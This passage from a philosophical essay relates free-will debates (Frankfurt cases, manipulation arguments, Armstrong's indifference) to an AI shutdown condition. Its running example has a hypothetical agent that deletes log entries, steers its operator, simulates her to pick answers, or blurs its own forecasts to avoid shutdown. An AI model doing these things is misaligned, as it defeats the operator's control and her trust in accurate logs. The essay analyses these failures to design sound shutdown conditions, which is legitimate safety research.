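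One approach is to say that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y, only about what it did and saw. While choosing, the robot didn't yet know its action, so it could usefully ask what followed from each option. Once it knows its action and its code, those questions become empty. This approach has to deal with spurious proofs, because a robot that becomes sure of its action too early can reason its way into taking the $5. Abram Demski objected to Taylor that her proposal relied on the logician's "if", which makes a statement true whenever its first part is false. He would rather use conditional probabilities, and treat them as basic instead of defining them by a division that can come out as 0/0. He believes this could let an agent escape the five-and-ten problem.

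Taylor came to prefer the other approach, in which a robot that acted differently would have had different source code. If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been B, and it would have seen B when it looked. That world is consistent, but its history must differ from ours because somebody must have written B. This resembles the compatibilist idea that if Mara had left the button alone, the past would have been different all the way back.

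Demski thought that this only moved the difficulty further back, and that the imagined worlds could be too strange to guide a decision. Suppose a robot has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always paid 10 and right 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. Robots with such code might mostly exist in worlds where right pays 100. The robot would then go right and collect 5. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a program designed to pick the best option picking the worse one. She also acknowledged that her theory wasn't fully worked out.

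Demski's objection seems serious for a robot choosing its own action, but it matters less when we talk about Mara. A colleague who says that Mara would have had to be asleep to ignore 14 errors has already imagined a different brain state, and nobody is relying on his remark to decide what to do.

### What the agent has to know

According to Taylor, if there is no fact about what would have happened, what is open from one standpoint may be settled from another. The options seem open to a chooser only because she hasn't finished computing. That limitation doesn't apply to an observer with more computing power, or to the chooser herself a minute later. At 16:59 Mara doesn't know whether she will press, although the agent knew at 16:00, and neither is mistaken.

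For List, openness depends on the level of description and not on what anybody knows. For Taylor, it is a lack of knowledge, which an incompatibilist will say isn't freedom. But an account of *deciding* needs only the chooser to lack this knowledge. If deciding also required that nobody else could have it, Mara would stop deciding things once someone had a computer fast enough to predict her. The agent would stop deciding too, since a larger machine could predict whether it will obey her.

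The agent only needs to know what the function returns for each log, which is an ordinary question. It doesn't need to suppose that M(14) is anything other than "press". It is in Alexei's position with respect to its model of Mara. To find out what would happen if the button were not pressed, it can intervene on the button in the model and leave the function unchanged. The five-and-ten problem arises only for an agent reasoning about its own output, so the agent may face it when considering whether to obey, but not when predicting what Mara will do.

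Mara is in Emmy's position. Even if she had the agent's model, running it on herself would just be a slow way of deciding.

Taylor saw a drawback in tying openness to what each observer knows, because one agent can hardly judge another's choice if they disagree about what else was possible. The morning after Mara presses the button, everyone knows what she did, but her supervisor may still ask whether she should have left the agent running. In practice, he can compare what happened with what would have happened if she hadn't pressed it, without settling whether she could have chosen not to.

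### The simulated operator

Now suppose that the agent gets its forecast by running an exact simulation of Mara. At 16:00 the simulated Mara opens the log, sees 14 errors, hesitates, and presses the shutdown button. Meanwhile, the real Mara is eating a sandwich. Has the real Mara decided to shut the agent down?

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, tell a similar story about John, a cook. One night, scientists scan him and his apartment and start a simulation inside a locked safe to predict his breakfast. In the morning he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The simulation predicts the same omelette. It might finish before John wakes up or a week later, but Krumm and Müller argue that this can't affect whether he chose freely, because in both cases his state the night before was enough to produce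 the result. They think it matters more whether the simulation had to "think about John's late wife", in some sense. If it did, and if John is the pattern of thoughts and not the matter in his apartment, then the safe contained another instance of John, and John was the source of the prediction as well as the omelette.

Krumm and Müller conjecture that, although a universal computer can reproduce the output of any other program, for most programs it can do so only through some form of step-by-step simulation. They haven't proved this or settled on the right way to state it formally. Even if it's true, it wouldn't satisfy everyone. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) argues that the amount of computation a choice requires can't make someone its source, because an "expensive determination is still a determination". Krumm and Müller don't rely on the amount of computation,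 but an incompatibilist can adapt the objection by saying that John's thoughts have causes outside him wherever they occur.

Predicting Mara's decision may not require a simulation. Her colleague can do it by noticing that 14 is more than 10, and nobody would say that Mara decided anything when he made this comparison. So whether a forecast can contain a decision depends on how the forecaster arrived at it. Between the comparison and the exact simulation lie many models that reproduce only some of her thinking. Demski and Garrabrant mention a similar idea, that an agent has complete "logical control" over an exact copy and much less over an approximate one, but they ask how this would work.

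One answer to the question about Mara is yes, because there is only one computation. Her brain and the simulation compute the same function on the same input, like the two calculators, so the decision is made once the simulation has produced "press". This is a good reason for Mara to choose as though she were choosing for both, but a poor reason to say that she decided at 16:00, because a function's values don't come into being at a particular time. M(14) was "press" last week too, and M(50) is "press" although no log has ever shown 50 errors. If the decision is a mathematical fact, it can't serve as a shutdown condition, which has to refer to an event. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what sort of thing a computation is.

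Another answer is no, because the decision is an event in Mara's brain. A calculator in Tokyo hasn't displayed 7,336 just because one in Paris has. Philosophers call the sum a *type* and each display of its result a *token*, and on this view the shutdown condition refers only to the token in the operator's head at about 17:00. This fits ordinary speech, but it shouldn't rest on anything special about brain tissue. If surgeons had replaced a few of Mara's neurons with chips that did the same job, she would still be the one deciding. The event in the office is distinctive because it occurs in the person whom the designer put in charge.

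It is also possible that *the simulation is a second decider*. If deciding is a process of weighing options, and the simulation reproduces that process in full, then someone or something made a decision at 16:00, but not necessarily Mara. The statistician Radford Neal discusses a comparable case in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to bed on Sunday and wake her once or twice, depending on a coin toss, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. Neal notes that the two awakenings wouldn't be exactly alike, since a fly on the wall might crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday. He suggests thinking of the two Beauties as "children" of the Beauty who went to sleep on Sunday. The simulated Mara and the Mara with the sandwich are likewise successors of the woman the agent scanned, and they begin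 to differ as soon as something happens to only one of them.

For the shutdown condition, the second-decider answer and the brain-event answer have nearly the same implications, as long as the designer appointed only one operator. A strong practical reason not to count the simulated Mara as a second operator is that the agent chooses what she reads. If it stood to gain from being shut down, it could show her a log with 50 errors and obey the result, much as the agent with the tiny arm presses its own button. It could also run 1,000 copies of her with slightly different logs and act on whichever answer it liked. A simulated press at 16:00 is excellent evidence of what Mara will do, but she hasn't done it yet. How the agent should use that evidence in the meantime depends on how the condition treats the time of a decision.

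### Whose decision is it?

In *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, Vladimir Nesov argues that a person makes her own decisions even though everything she does obeys physical law. Simulating her behavior doesn't change this, because she is still the reason for that behavior. By this argument, even if Mara hasn't decided by 16:00 and the result already exists, the agent hasn't taken over her decision.

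Nesov compares a simulated person to a program that a compiler has translated into machine code. Even if the machine code looks nothing like the program and someone has deleted the original, what the programmer wrote still explains what the machine does. He thinks a human body is also rather like machine code, a clumsy physical implementation of a person. A superintelligence could run a better implementation, but it still wouldn't be making her decisions for her. It could only find out what she decides by working through her reasons or something equivalent to them.

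This seems right about an agent that only predicts. If Mara had cared less about errors, the forecast would have been different, but changing a forecast locked in a safe would not have changed her reasons. Nesov's comparison may prove too much, however. If her body is just one implementation among others, it's harder to say why the Mara in the office has more authority than the one in the computer. The explanation can come from the designer's choice of operator, but not from the computation.

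Commenters on Nesov's essay pressed him about predictors that can also choose a person's inputs. Someone who knows how a person's output depends on her inputs, and can choose those inputs, can choose the output. One commenter compared this to boiling a kettle, where the cook clearly controls whether the water boils even though she doesn't direct each molecule. Another accepted that a person under such influence still makes decisions, but said this isn't the free will he wants if somebody else has arranged every situation in which he decides.

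Nesov answered that strong manipulation replaces the person, so whatever chooses afterwards is no longer her. That may be true of brainwashing, but it's hard to believe when the agent only deletes five entries from a log. Mara then reads 9 errors, applies her usual rule with a clear head, and doesn't press the button. She is still entirely herself, even though the agent has brought about the decision it was aiming for.

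## Predictors that stand ready to intervene and predictors that steer

When the agent deletes five entries from the log, it knows what Mara will decide and uses that knowledge to get the decision it wants. An agent that only forecasts her decision has the same knowledge but doesn't use it to influence her. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes this distinction between knowledge and its use in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, which retells one real decision in six ways.

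### Petrov's breakfast

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw early-warning satellites report five nuclear missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. He disobeyed orders and didn't pass the report on. Soviet policy was to launch on warning, so he may have prevented a nuclear war. Armstrong asks whether Petrov had free will when he decided this, and then varies the story:

1. Petrov decides not to pass on the report, as he really did.
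2. The incident is still going on, and Petrov hasn't decided yet.
3. The incident is over, but we don't know what he decided.
4. We know that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge.
5. We know this, and we also know that somebody gave him the porridge in order to settle his decision.
6. A man with a gun forces Petrov not to pass on the report.

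Armstrong argues that Petrov is equally free in the first three versions. Our ignorance of the outcome can't make him freer, and if he is free while he deliberates, it remains true afterward that he was free. This argument is hard to dispute, and it also applies to a forecast of Mara's decision that the agent does not disclose.

The discovery about the eggs is more uncomfortable, but probably not because of what anyone knows. The operator's breakfast is no evidence about missiles, so if it tipped his decision, he was already less responsive to reasons than we had hoped before anyone found out.

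If somebody picks the porridge on purpose, which Armstrong calls manipulation, Petrov's brain may go through exactly the same states as if the kitchen had run out of eggs. Armstrong calls the gunman's threat coercion, and points out that even this leaves Petrov with a choice, since Petrov can stay silent or die. Whatever Petrov has lost therefore depends partly on his circumstances, not only on what goes on inside him. Armstrong concludes that an AI may not need to promise people free will, but it should not manipulate or coerce them.

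### Black and Jones

Frankfurt (1969) examined threats like the gunman's in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. We excuse people who give in to a terrible threat, and a natural explanation is that they couldn't have done otherwise. This explanation relies on what Frankfurt called the principle of alternate possibilities: a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise.

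Frankfurt describes three men who each decide to do something and then hear that they will suffer horribly unless they do it. The first is so stubborn that no threat could have changed his mind. The second panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from terror alone. The third would have given in to the threat, but it doesn't influence what he does, because he acts for the reasons he already had. Frankfurt excuses only the man who panicked.

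One could object that this man was still able to accept the punishment. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a predictor. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make Jones decide on the action Black wants, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference in Jones's brain. Jones decides on that action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

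Frankfurt writes of Jones that "what action he performs is not up to him," but thinks Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did. Under Frankfurt's replacement principle, a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he couldn't have done otherwise. If the principle left out "only", an incompatibilist could argue that everyone in a deterministic world acts because they can't do otherwise, so no one there is responsible.

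In a footnote, Frankfurt denies that Black's skill assumes determinism. Perhaps Jones's face has always twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other, so Black can use the twitch to predict his choice. There has to be some causal connection between the twitch and what follows, but nothing earlier need have determined the twitch. Frankfurt also says that a machine, or natural forces with no purpose, could take Black's place. The fuse that was about to blow at 17:00 was such a force, but it threatened only the outcome of Mara's choice, whereas Black would have changed the choice itself.

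### Can Black know in time?

Robert Kane and David Widerker argued that the connection between the sign and the decision undermines the example. *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* (Cain 2014) describes Widerker's version, in which the sign is a blush. Black will step in unless Jones blushes at a certain time. Jones blushes, and shortly afterwards he decides on his own. The objection is meant to hold whether or not the blush guarantees the decision.

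- If it does, the decision was already determined when Jones blushed. Libertarians won't agree that he is responsible for it, so the example takes for granted something they deny.
- If it doesn't, Jones could have blushed and then decided the other way, so he had an alternative after all.

Kane's version of the objection works without a prior sign, such as a blush, of what Jones will choose. If nothing determines a choice until it happens, Black can't know it in advance. If he waits to see what Jones chooses, it's too late to intervene. If he acts earlier and makes Jones choose, Black is responsible for the choice and Jones isn't.

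Cain replies that "undetermined until it happens" can mean either that no earlier moment settled the outcome or that all of earlier history together didn't settle it. He thinks libertarians typically need only the first, weaker claim, and he uses an imaginary atom to show that a controller can still get the outcome he wants if that claim is true. The atom moves at random but never jumps, and the controller wants it to be at point P at noon. He leaves it alone as long as it is less than a tenth of a meter from P during the last tenth of a second, less than a hundredth of a meter away during the last hundredth of a second, and so on. If the atom ever breaks this rule, he still has time to push it back. If it never does, it must be at P at noon because it can't jump, even though at every moment before noon it could still have strayed.

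This defeats Kane's argument as a general proof. But it's unclear whether a human decision ever approaches its result so smoothly. Cain also accepts that his reply doesn't directly apply to Widerker's argument, in which the sign comes at a fixed time.

In *Moral responsibility without alternative possibilities*, Eleonore Stump tries to do without the earlier sign. In the example, a neurosurgeon named Grey has found that Jones's decisions to vote Republican always begin with the firing of neurons *a*, *b* and *c*, and his decisions to vote Democrat with *x*, *y* and *z*. Grey's device interrupts any sequence that starts with *x*, *y* and *z* and triggers the Republican one instead. Because the device reacts to the beginning of the decision, nothing before the decision has to determine it. Widerker objects that Jones still had the power to prevent *a*, *b* and *c* from firing. Stump answers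 that this would be a mental act that involved no neurons, as if Jones's mind acted on his brain from outside.

Even so, Jones could have begun to decide differently, just as the other Jones could have failed to blush. Philosophers call this sort of alternative a "flicker of freedom". The usual answer is that a blush is too slight to make anyone responsible. In *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, Lockie (2014) thinks the alternative looks slight only because of how people describe it. Suppose an intervener is ready to bring about a shooting if the gunman isn't going to decide on it himself. The victim dies either way, but the gunman commits murder only if he decides on the shooting himself, and that difference is large even if its only outward sign is a blush.

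Widerker is still a libertarian, but he now believes that a Frankfurt-style case succeeds. In his newer example, Jones has promised to visit his uncle in the hospital before an operation. On the way he meets Mary, an old girlfriend who is in town for a couple of hours. While he deliberates, an unnoticed change in his brain removes something he would need in order to decide to go to the hospital. He decides to stay with Mary, though nothing compels him to. Lockie replies that Jones could have deliberated his way towards the visit until the change in his brain stopped him, and that nobody would have blamed him then. He would still have missed the visit, but that does seem enough to excuse him.

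Some compatibilists don't accept that Jones lacked an alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think Black leaves intact the basis of Jones's ability to decide otherwise and would merely interfere if Jones started to use that ability. The encyclopedia reports no clear winner in the debate.

### The agent in Black's place

Suppose the agent wants to keep running and can use its model of Mara to predict her as well as Black predicts Jones. As long as the model predicts that she won't press the button, the agent does nothing. If the model predicts that she will, the agent will do something at 16:59 that changes her mind. Today the log shows 3 errors. Mara sees no reason to press the button, so she doesn't.

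On Frankfurt's view, she is fully responsible for this. If even 3 errors were a serious warning and she should have known it, her supervisor can fairly blame her. But she had no control over whether the agent stopped, because it would have kept running even if the log had shown 14 or 50 errors.

The agent also follows its instruction literally. It would stop if Mara decided to shut it down, but it makes sure she never decides to. If a thousand days pass without a bad log, its record will look the same as that of an agent that would have let her shut it down. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to find out what the agent would have done if a bad log had appeared.

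The libertarian replies to Frankfurt don't give Mara much protection. If nothing determines her decision until she makes it, the agent can't be sure of catching it in time. But if it catches 97 of every 100 decisions to press, she can stop it only 3 times in 100, so she isn't in charge of it, even though she had an alternative every time, as Kane would insist. Black had to be infallible because Frankfurt wanted a man with no alternative at all, whereas an agent can usually keep itself running without being infallible. The "flicker of freedom" reply doesn't help either, because Mara could begin deciding to press, which would clear her of blame, and the agent would still go on running.

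A shutdown condition therefore needs more than responsibility does, because Mara's control of the agent depends on what would have happened if she had chosen differently, while Jones's responsibility depends on what actually led him to act. Mara needs some regulative control, at least in the modest sense that a worse log would have led her to press the button and pressing it would have stopped the agent. A compatibilist and an incompatibilist can agree on whether she has this much control. Carey and Everitt's vigilance requirement would also rule out this agent, because the agent keeps her from asking for a shutdown when she should.

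### Plum and Ernie

On a day with 14 errors, the agent would have to stop standing by and change Mara's mind. Incompatibilists have used decisions that somebody else produces to argue against the freedom of all determined decisions. Derk Pereboom's four cases are about Professor Plum, who decides to kill White for selfish reasons. Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions every time: he responds to reasons, for example, and his act fits his higher-order attitudes. According to the survey by De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, only the origin of his selfishness changes:

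1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason. It makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and they know this will lead him to decide on the killing.
2. Manipulators programmed Plum in advance to behave as they intended.
3. Plum grew up in an egoistic society that gave him the same tendencies.
4. Plum came to have the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, without any manipulators.

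Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined the decision in all four cases. If so, ordinary Plum isn't responsible, and neither is anybody else in a deterministic world. Robert Kane made a similar argument in which the manipulated people are the citizens of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community built on behavioral conditioning (Murray and Lombrozo 2017).

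Alfred Mele's manipulator has more in common with an agent that owns a fully predictive model. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes the story in full. A goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its complete state, so she can work out which zygote, or fertilized egg, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote inside a woman called Mary. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is sane, self-controlled and good at deliberating. He thinks it over, judges the act to be best, and does it. Mele's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

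1. Because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie isn't free, and he isn't responsible for anything.
2. For purposes of freedom and responsibility, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible.

To defend the second premise, Mele imagines another deterministic universe where the same zygote forms in Mary in the normal way. Ernie lives exactly the same life there. He has no say in either universe over what produced the zygote, what else existed at the time, or what the laws of nature are. It's hard to see how Diana's plans could make him less free than his double.

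### Two compatibilist replies

Some compatibilists, including Frankfurt, take the hard line and accept that the manipulated person is free and responsible. Frankfurt held that how freely someone acts doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions that lead him to choose. Michael McKenna makes the hard line easier to accept by going through Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He starts with ordinary Plum and argues that someone with an open mind has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, so she should suspend judgment about him. If none of the differences between the cases matter, she should also suspend judgment about the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control. McKenna adds that some new parents and religious converts change radically without having planned it, and we don't usually stop holding them responsible.

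McKenna shows that Pereboom needs a reason for starting at his end of the series. But taking the hard line means giving up, or at least suspending, what is probably our most confident judgment about any of the four Plums.

The soft line is to agree that the manipulated person isn't responsible and add a condition on how the process behind the act arose. A companion paper, *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024), compares two families of such conditions. On *bypassing* views, people are excused if they acquired their attitudes in a way that bypassed their own capacities to assess them. In one case, a team of psychologists replaces the values of Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, with a murderer's while she sleeps, and she kills a neighbor the next afternoon. A bypassing theorist can excuse both Sally and Natalie, whom a freak electromagnetic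 storm changed in the same way. Ernie is harder to excuse, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

*Manipulator-focused* views excuse people because they are subject to somebody else's will. Gideon Yaffe compares two people who grow up in a dark room, one held by a captor who wants to make him docile and the other there by misfortune. If the captive began to turn out differently, the captor would steer him back on course. Nobody would do this to the other person, so the captive has fewer lives open to him. Views of this kind can excuse Ernie but usually not Natalie.

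De Marco and Cyr point out that the manipulator's continued watching can't be what matters in every case. If the psychologists died as soon as they had finished with Sally, she would seem no more responsible. The case of Black and Jones also counts against these views, since Black watches Jones and is ready to put him back on course, yet Jones seems responsible. Mara's position on the day with 3 errors is similar, because the agent has closed off some of the lives she might have led but has not affected the decision she made.

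Buckareff gives another soft-line reply, which bears on the word "decides". In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, he argues that direct manipulation changes which causal process is going on, so that the process no longer counts as an exercise of intentional agency. If he is right and somebody produced Mara's press by stimulating her brain, she wouldn't have decided anything, freely or otherwise. That seems the right result for a designer who wants the agent to respond to Mara and not to whoever controls the equipment.

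Kearns thinks the zygote argument fails whatever reason is given for calling Ernie unfree. If the reason is that his acts are determined, only people who are already incompatibilists will accept it. If the reason is that Diana manipulated him, he differs from ordinary people in the respect that matters, and the second premise is false. The same goes for a combination of the two. To isolate the manipulation, Kearns imagines that every few seconds there is a small chance Ernie becomes incapacitated. If this never happens, Ernie does everything Diana planned, though nothing determined that he would. Some people would still call him unfree.

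De Marco and Cyr describe several such cases, which also help answer an objection from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias that manipulation arguments require perfect prediction, which determinism doesn't guarantee. If Ernie still seems unfree when he might have fainted, the argument doesn't require Diana to be certain of what he would do. Likewise, whatever is wrong with steering Mara is just as wrong when the forecast is 97% as when it is 100%.

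Almost none of these conditions rules out deleting five entries from the log, because the deletion leaves Mara's values and judgment unchanged. The survey by De Marco and Cyr does not cover cases that depend on what a person knew, and Mara would certainly have an excuse if anyone blamed her for not pressing. But a designer who required only that the operator's values and reasoning be her own would have no grounds to object to this agent, so the designer also has to specify what the agent may not do to the operator.

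### Influence that nobody can avoid

No agent could follow a rule against influencing the operator's decision. Armstrong imagines a butler who knows which breakfast will lead Petrov to which decision. The butler has to serve eggs or porridge, or let him go hungry, which will also have consequences. The agent likewise has to show the log entries in some order and at some time, or not show them. Even switching itself off at 16:00 would take the decision away from Mara. Armstrong thinks it would be foolish to try to solve the problem by restricting what the AI knows.

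He suggests a form of indifference instead. The AI should know how its actions affect people's decisions but ignore that influence when choosing how to act. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already described an "indifferent" agent with no motive to manipulate the process by which it acquires its values. The later proposal covers human decisions in general, and he leaves its exact definition open.

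One way to make it exact for Mara is to have the agent calculate as if the chance of a press were the same whatever the agent did, a method related to utility indifference. In the earlier example, the agent gains 10 from running past 17:00, loses 1 by deleting the entries, and values being shut down at *s*. Here the agent uses 0.97 as the fixed chance of a press.

- Leaving the log alone is worth 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × *s* = 0.3 + 0.97*s*.
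- Deleting the entries is worth 0.3 + 0.97*s* − 1.

Deleting is now worse by exactly 1, no matter how much the agent wants to avoid shutdown. The agent still knows that deleting would keep Mara from pressing, but this no longer counts in favor of deleting.

Indifference to Mara's decision doesn't count against deleting the log entries either. If clearing old entries freed some storage and brought a net gain of 1, the agent would delete them, and Mara would lose her shutdown as a result. One commenter on Armstrong's proposal made a similar objection, arguing that someone who hands a child a deadly object that looks like a toy is to blame for the foreseeable harm, whether or not they wanted it. By that standard, an agent that can foresee nearly everything would be responsible for a great deal. Besides being indifferent to what Mara decides, the agent probably needs a duty to protect some of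 the things she relies on, such as an accurate log.

Indifference is also hard to combine with giving advice. If Mara asks what the 14 errors mean, the agent should choose the explanation that will help her understand them, and her understanding will affect what she does. The agent would have to aim at her understanding while ignoring which decision it leads to. This is coherent, and good doctors try to do it, but it's more complicated than ignoring every effect on her.

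Other commenters doubted that steering is always wrong. One wrote that if porridge would prevent a nuclear war, an AI ought to serve porridge, and that people already pay therapists and fitness instructors to influence them for their own good. That's a fair point about ethics, but a designer gives Mara a stop button because the agent's judgment might be mistaken. If the agent steers her whenever it is sure it knows best, the button can't protect her when the agent is sure but mistaken.

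### Would other values have led to another decision?

The discussion of *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* also produced a rival test, based on the operator's decision rather than the agent's reasons. Under this test, help that isn't manipulative lets the operator's choice depend on what the operator wants. If you ask an AI to help you choose shoes and you would have ended up with blue ones whatever your tastes had been, it has probably manipulated you.

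For example, two versions of Mara might both open a log with 14 errors. One cares most about avoiding errors, and the other about finishing the work on time. The agent can do one of three harmless things, and a model of each Mara gives the chance that she presses the button.

| What the agent does | Mara cares most about errors | Mara cares most about the work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the log in order of time | 97% | 5% | 92 points |
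| Shows the log with the worst errors last | 80% | 3% | 77 points |
| Adds a true note that the log came from a test machine | 1% | 1% | 0 points |

With the log in order of time, nearly everything depends on what Mara cares about, which is how it should be.

When the agent puts the worst errors last, the operator's decision still depends heavily on her values, so the agent passes the test. But if the agent chose this order to avoid a shutdown, it has cut the chance of one from 97% to 80%. Mele describes a similarly small influence. Carl has sworn off snacks for six months, and a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him one extra urge to snack each day. Carl gives in to about 5% of these urges. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility should depend on where the urges come from. He may well be right, but the manipulator would still cause Carl to eat about nine snacks over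 the six months. Under Armstrong's indifference, the agent would have no reason to prefer putting the worst errors last.

The true note fails the test completely, though it's the most useful thing the agent could tell her. Another commenter raised this problem using the example of a shop assistant who truthfully says that only blue shoes are in stock. Deleting five entries would produce much the same row of the table as the note, with both Maras leaving the button alone, so the test doesn't distinguish an honest correction from a falsified log. Trying more values doesn't solve this, because a Mara who also wanted to shut down faulty test machines would press despite the note, and a Mara with a limit of 8 errors would press despite the deletion.

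The test works better on the agent that only stands ready to intervene. On the day with 3 errors, that agent does nothing and Mara leaves the button alone. If she had been a person who thought 3 errors too many, the agent would have changed her mind, and she would still have left it alone. The test shows that her decision doesn't depend on her values, even on a day when the agent hasn't intervened. However, the test requires a model that the agent doesn't control. A critic of the shoe example objected that a manipulator could also interfere with our ability to think of the alternatives. The example's proposer replied that it was only a way of thinking about manipulation, not a definition that could withstand unlimited attempts to get around it.

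Another suggestion from the same discussion distinguishes the note from the deletion. The butler could tell Petrov how breakfast will affect him, and Petrov could then resist the effect if he didn't endorse it. If the agent told Mara that it had deleted five entries, she would press the button. If it told her that it had put the worst errors last because people tend to skim the end, she would read the end, and the chance that she would press would return to about 97%. If it told her that it had added the note because the note would probably change her mind, she could check where the log came from and still decide not to press.

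Disclosure also has problems. If Mara is contrary, she might press just because the agent had predicted she wouldn't, even if it had done nothing to steer her. The commenter also admitted that an AI much more intelligent than Petrov could explain only part of what it knew. For something as simple as the order of a log, Mara can avoid both problems by choosing the order herself at 09:00 and having the agent keep to it every day.

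## Whether "the operator decides to shut the agent down" is still well defined

Even if the agent keeps to that order, leaves the log alone and doesn't try to steer Mara, it still has to find the event it is waiting for among the neurons, hand movements and wires in its model.

### What the agent needs from the condition

An agent that plans ahead compares the physical histories that might follow from each of its actions. To use the condition in that comparison, it needs four things from the designer:

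- The condition must be true or false in every history, including those where Mara leans on the button by mistake or changes her mind halfway.
- If the condition comes true, it must do so at a particular time, because that is when the agent has to stop.
- The decision must belong to somebody, and the agent must know whose decisions count.
- There must be an answer to what would have happened if she had decided otherwise. The agent needs one to compare running with shutting down, and an inspector needs one to check that Mara is in control.

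People manage without this precision because they can ask. If Mara's supervisor isn't sure whether she decided to stop the agent or only thought about it, the supervisor can ask her. The agent has to sort through a huge number of imagined histories and can't ask her about each one.

If the designer defines the condition in physical terms, however elaborate, a fully predictive model contains the facts about Mara that make the condition true or false. The hard part is finding a definition that makes it true in the right histories.

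### Five definitions and four awkward evenings

Consider four things that could happen:

- At 16:30 Mara reaches for her coffee and her elbow hits the button.
- At 17:00 she reads 14 errors and resolves to stop the agent, but phones her colleague before pressing. He tells her that the log came from a test machine, and she leaves the agent running.
- She has a high fever and would press the button whatever the log showed. It shows 3 errors, and she presses.
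- At 16:00 the agent runs an exact simulation of her, and the simulated Mara presses a simulated button.

The table shows whether each of five definitions would count these as a decision to shut the agent down.

| Definition | Elbow | Change of mind | Fever | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The button goes down | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mara's brain forms an intention to press | No | Yes, at 17:00 | Yes | No |
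| A reasons-responsive process in Mara gives "stop" | No | Depends on where the process ends | No | No |
| Mara's algorithm gives "stop" | No | No | Depends on whether the fever is part of the algorithm | Yes |
| The agent predicts "stop" | Depends on what it predicts | No | Yes | Yes |

The button is the easiest to check and gives an exact time. But it doesn't show whose decision it was, and it can stay up even when Mara has definitely decided, for example if it has jammed.

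The agent could date an event in Mara's brain to the millisecond, but somebody has to choose which event counts as her decision. If it is the moment she forms an intention, the agent stops at 17:00 and Mara never gets to use what her colleague tells her. If it is the last command to her muscles, the agent waits, but it then ignores her when she asks the colleague to press the button for her.

Requiring a reasons-responsive process is the only definition that clearly excludes an order Mara gives because of her fever. I expect many designers to like this at first, but it makes the agent judge whether its operator is fit to stop it, when the agent may have something to gain from the answer. If the agent obeys Mara while she is feverish, it usually loses only an evening's work.

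The algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, so it has no date. To turn it into an event, the designer must specify that it is the output Mara's brain computes this evening, and so must again decide which brain event to choose.

A prediction happens in the agent, not in Mara. It also has to be a prediction *of* something, which needs its own definition and brings that definition's problems with it. An agent that predicts button movements would count the elbow press as a decision, while one that predicts intentions wouldn't. Worse, the agent can influence its own predictions. If it wants to keep running, it can avoid looking closely at the log and leave its forecast at 60%.

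A combined definition works better than any of the five alone. It counts Mara as deciding to shut the agent down when the button goes down *because* she intends to stop the agent. The press determines when the decision happens, and her intention determines whose decision it is. This definition includes the fever case but excludes the simulation and the intention she abandons after the phone call. It also excludes the press with her elbow, though a cautious designer might have the agent stop in that case too and let Mara restart it. Thorstad's "shutdown request" is similar, since people can make a request by pressing a button or in some other way. He also ties the request to specified circumstances, because the right response may vary between them. That would let a designer write a separate rule for evenings when a hospital depends on the agent.

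### "She decides" and "she would decide"

At 16:00 the combined condition is still false, however good the forecast, and if the agent stopped then, Mara would have nothing to decide at 17:00. The designer could avoid this conflict by telling the agent to stop if Mara *would* decide to shut it down, supposing it kept running and left the log alone. This condition is well defined but differs from the original one. It is true at 16:00 and remains true after the agent has stopped.

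"The operator decides to shut the agent down" is well defined only if it includes a deadline. Mara will shut down every agent eventually, if only to replace it with a newer one. Without a deadline, an agent that could foresee this would have to stop as soon as it started.

It also needs a description of the circumstances in which she would decide, such as whether she would have heard from her colleague by then. The agent can't get the circumstances she will actually meet from a model of Mara alone, even a fully predictive one. A call from a hospital at 16:40 might change her mind, and an agent that modeled only the office wouldn't foresee it. If the agent waits, it doesn't have to foresee the call, because Mara will take the call herself and can consider it when she decides.

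The case for stopping early is strongest when the agent may be doing damage in the meantime. Even then, the agent could leave the decision to the operator by pausing its risky work at 16:00 and asking her to read the log, so that she makes a real decision at 16:05. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem allows this, but Thornley's might not, because it forbids the agent to try to cause a press.

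### Compensating the agent for a press

Whichever event the designer chooses, an agent that can foresee it may have a reason to prevent it or bring it about. Utility indifference is meant to remove that reason by making the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent. It also tests the fourth requirement, because the agent has to put a value on an outcome that its model may rule out.

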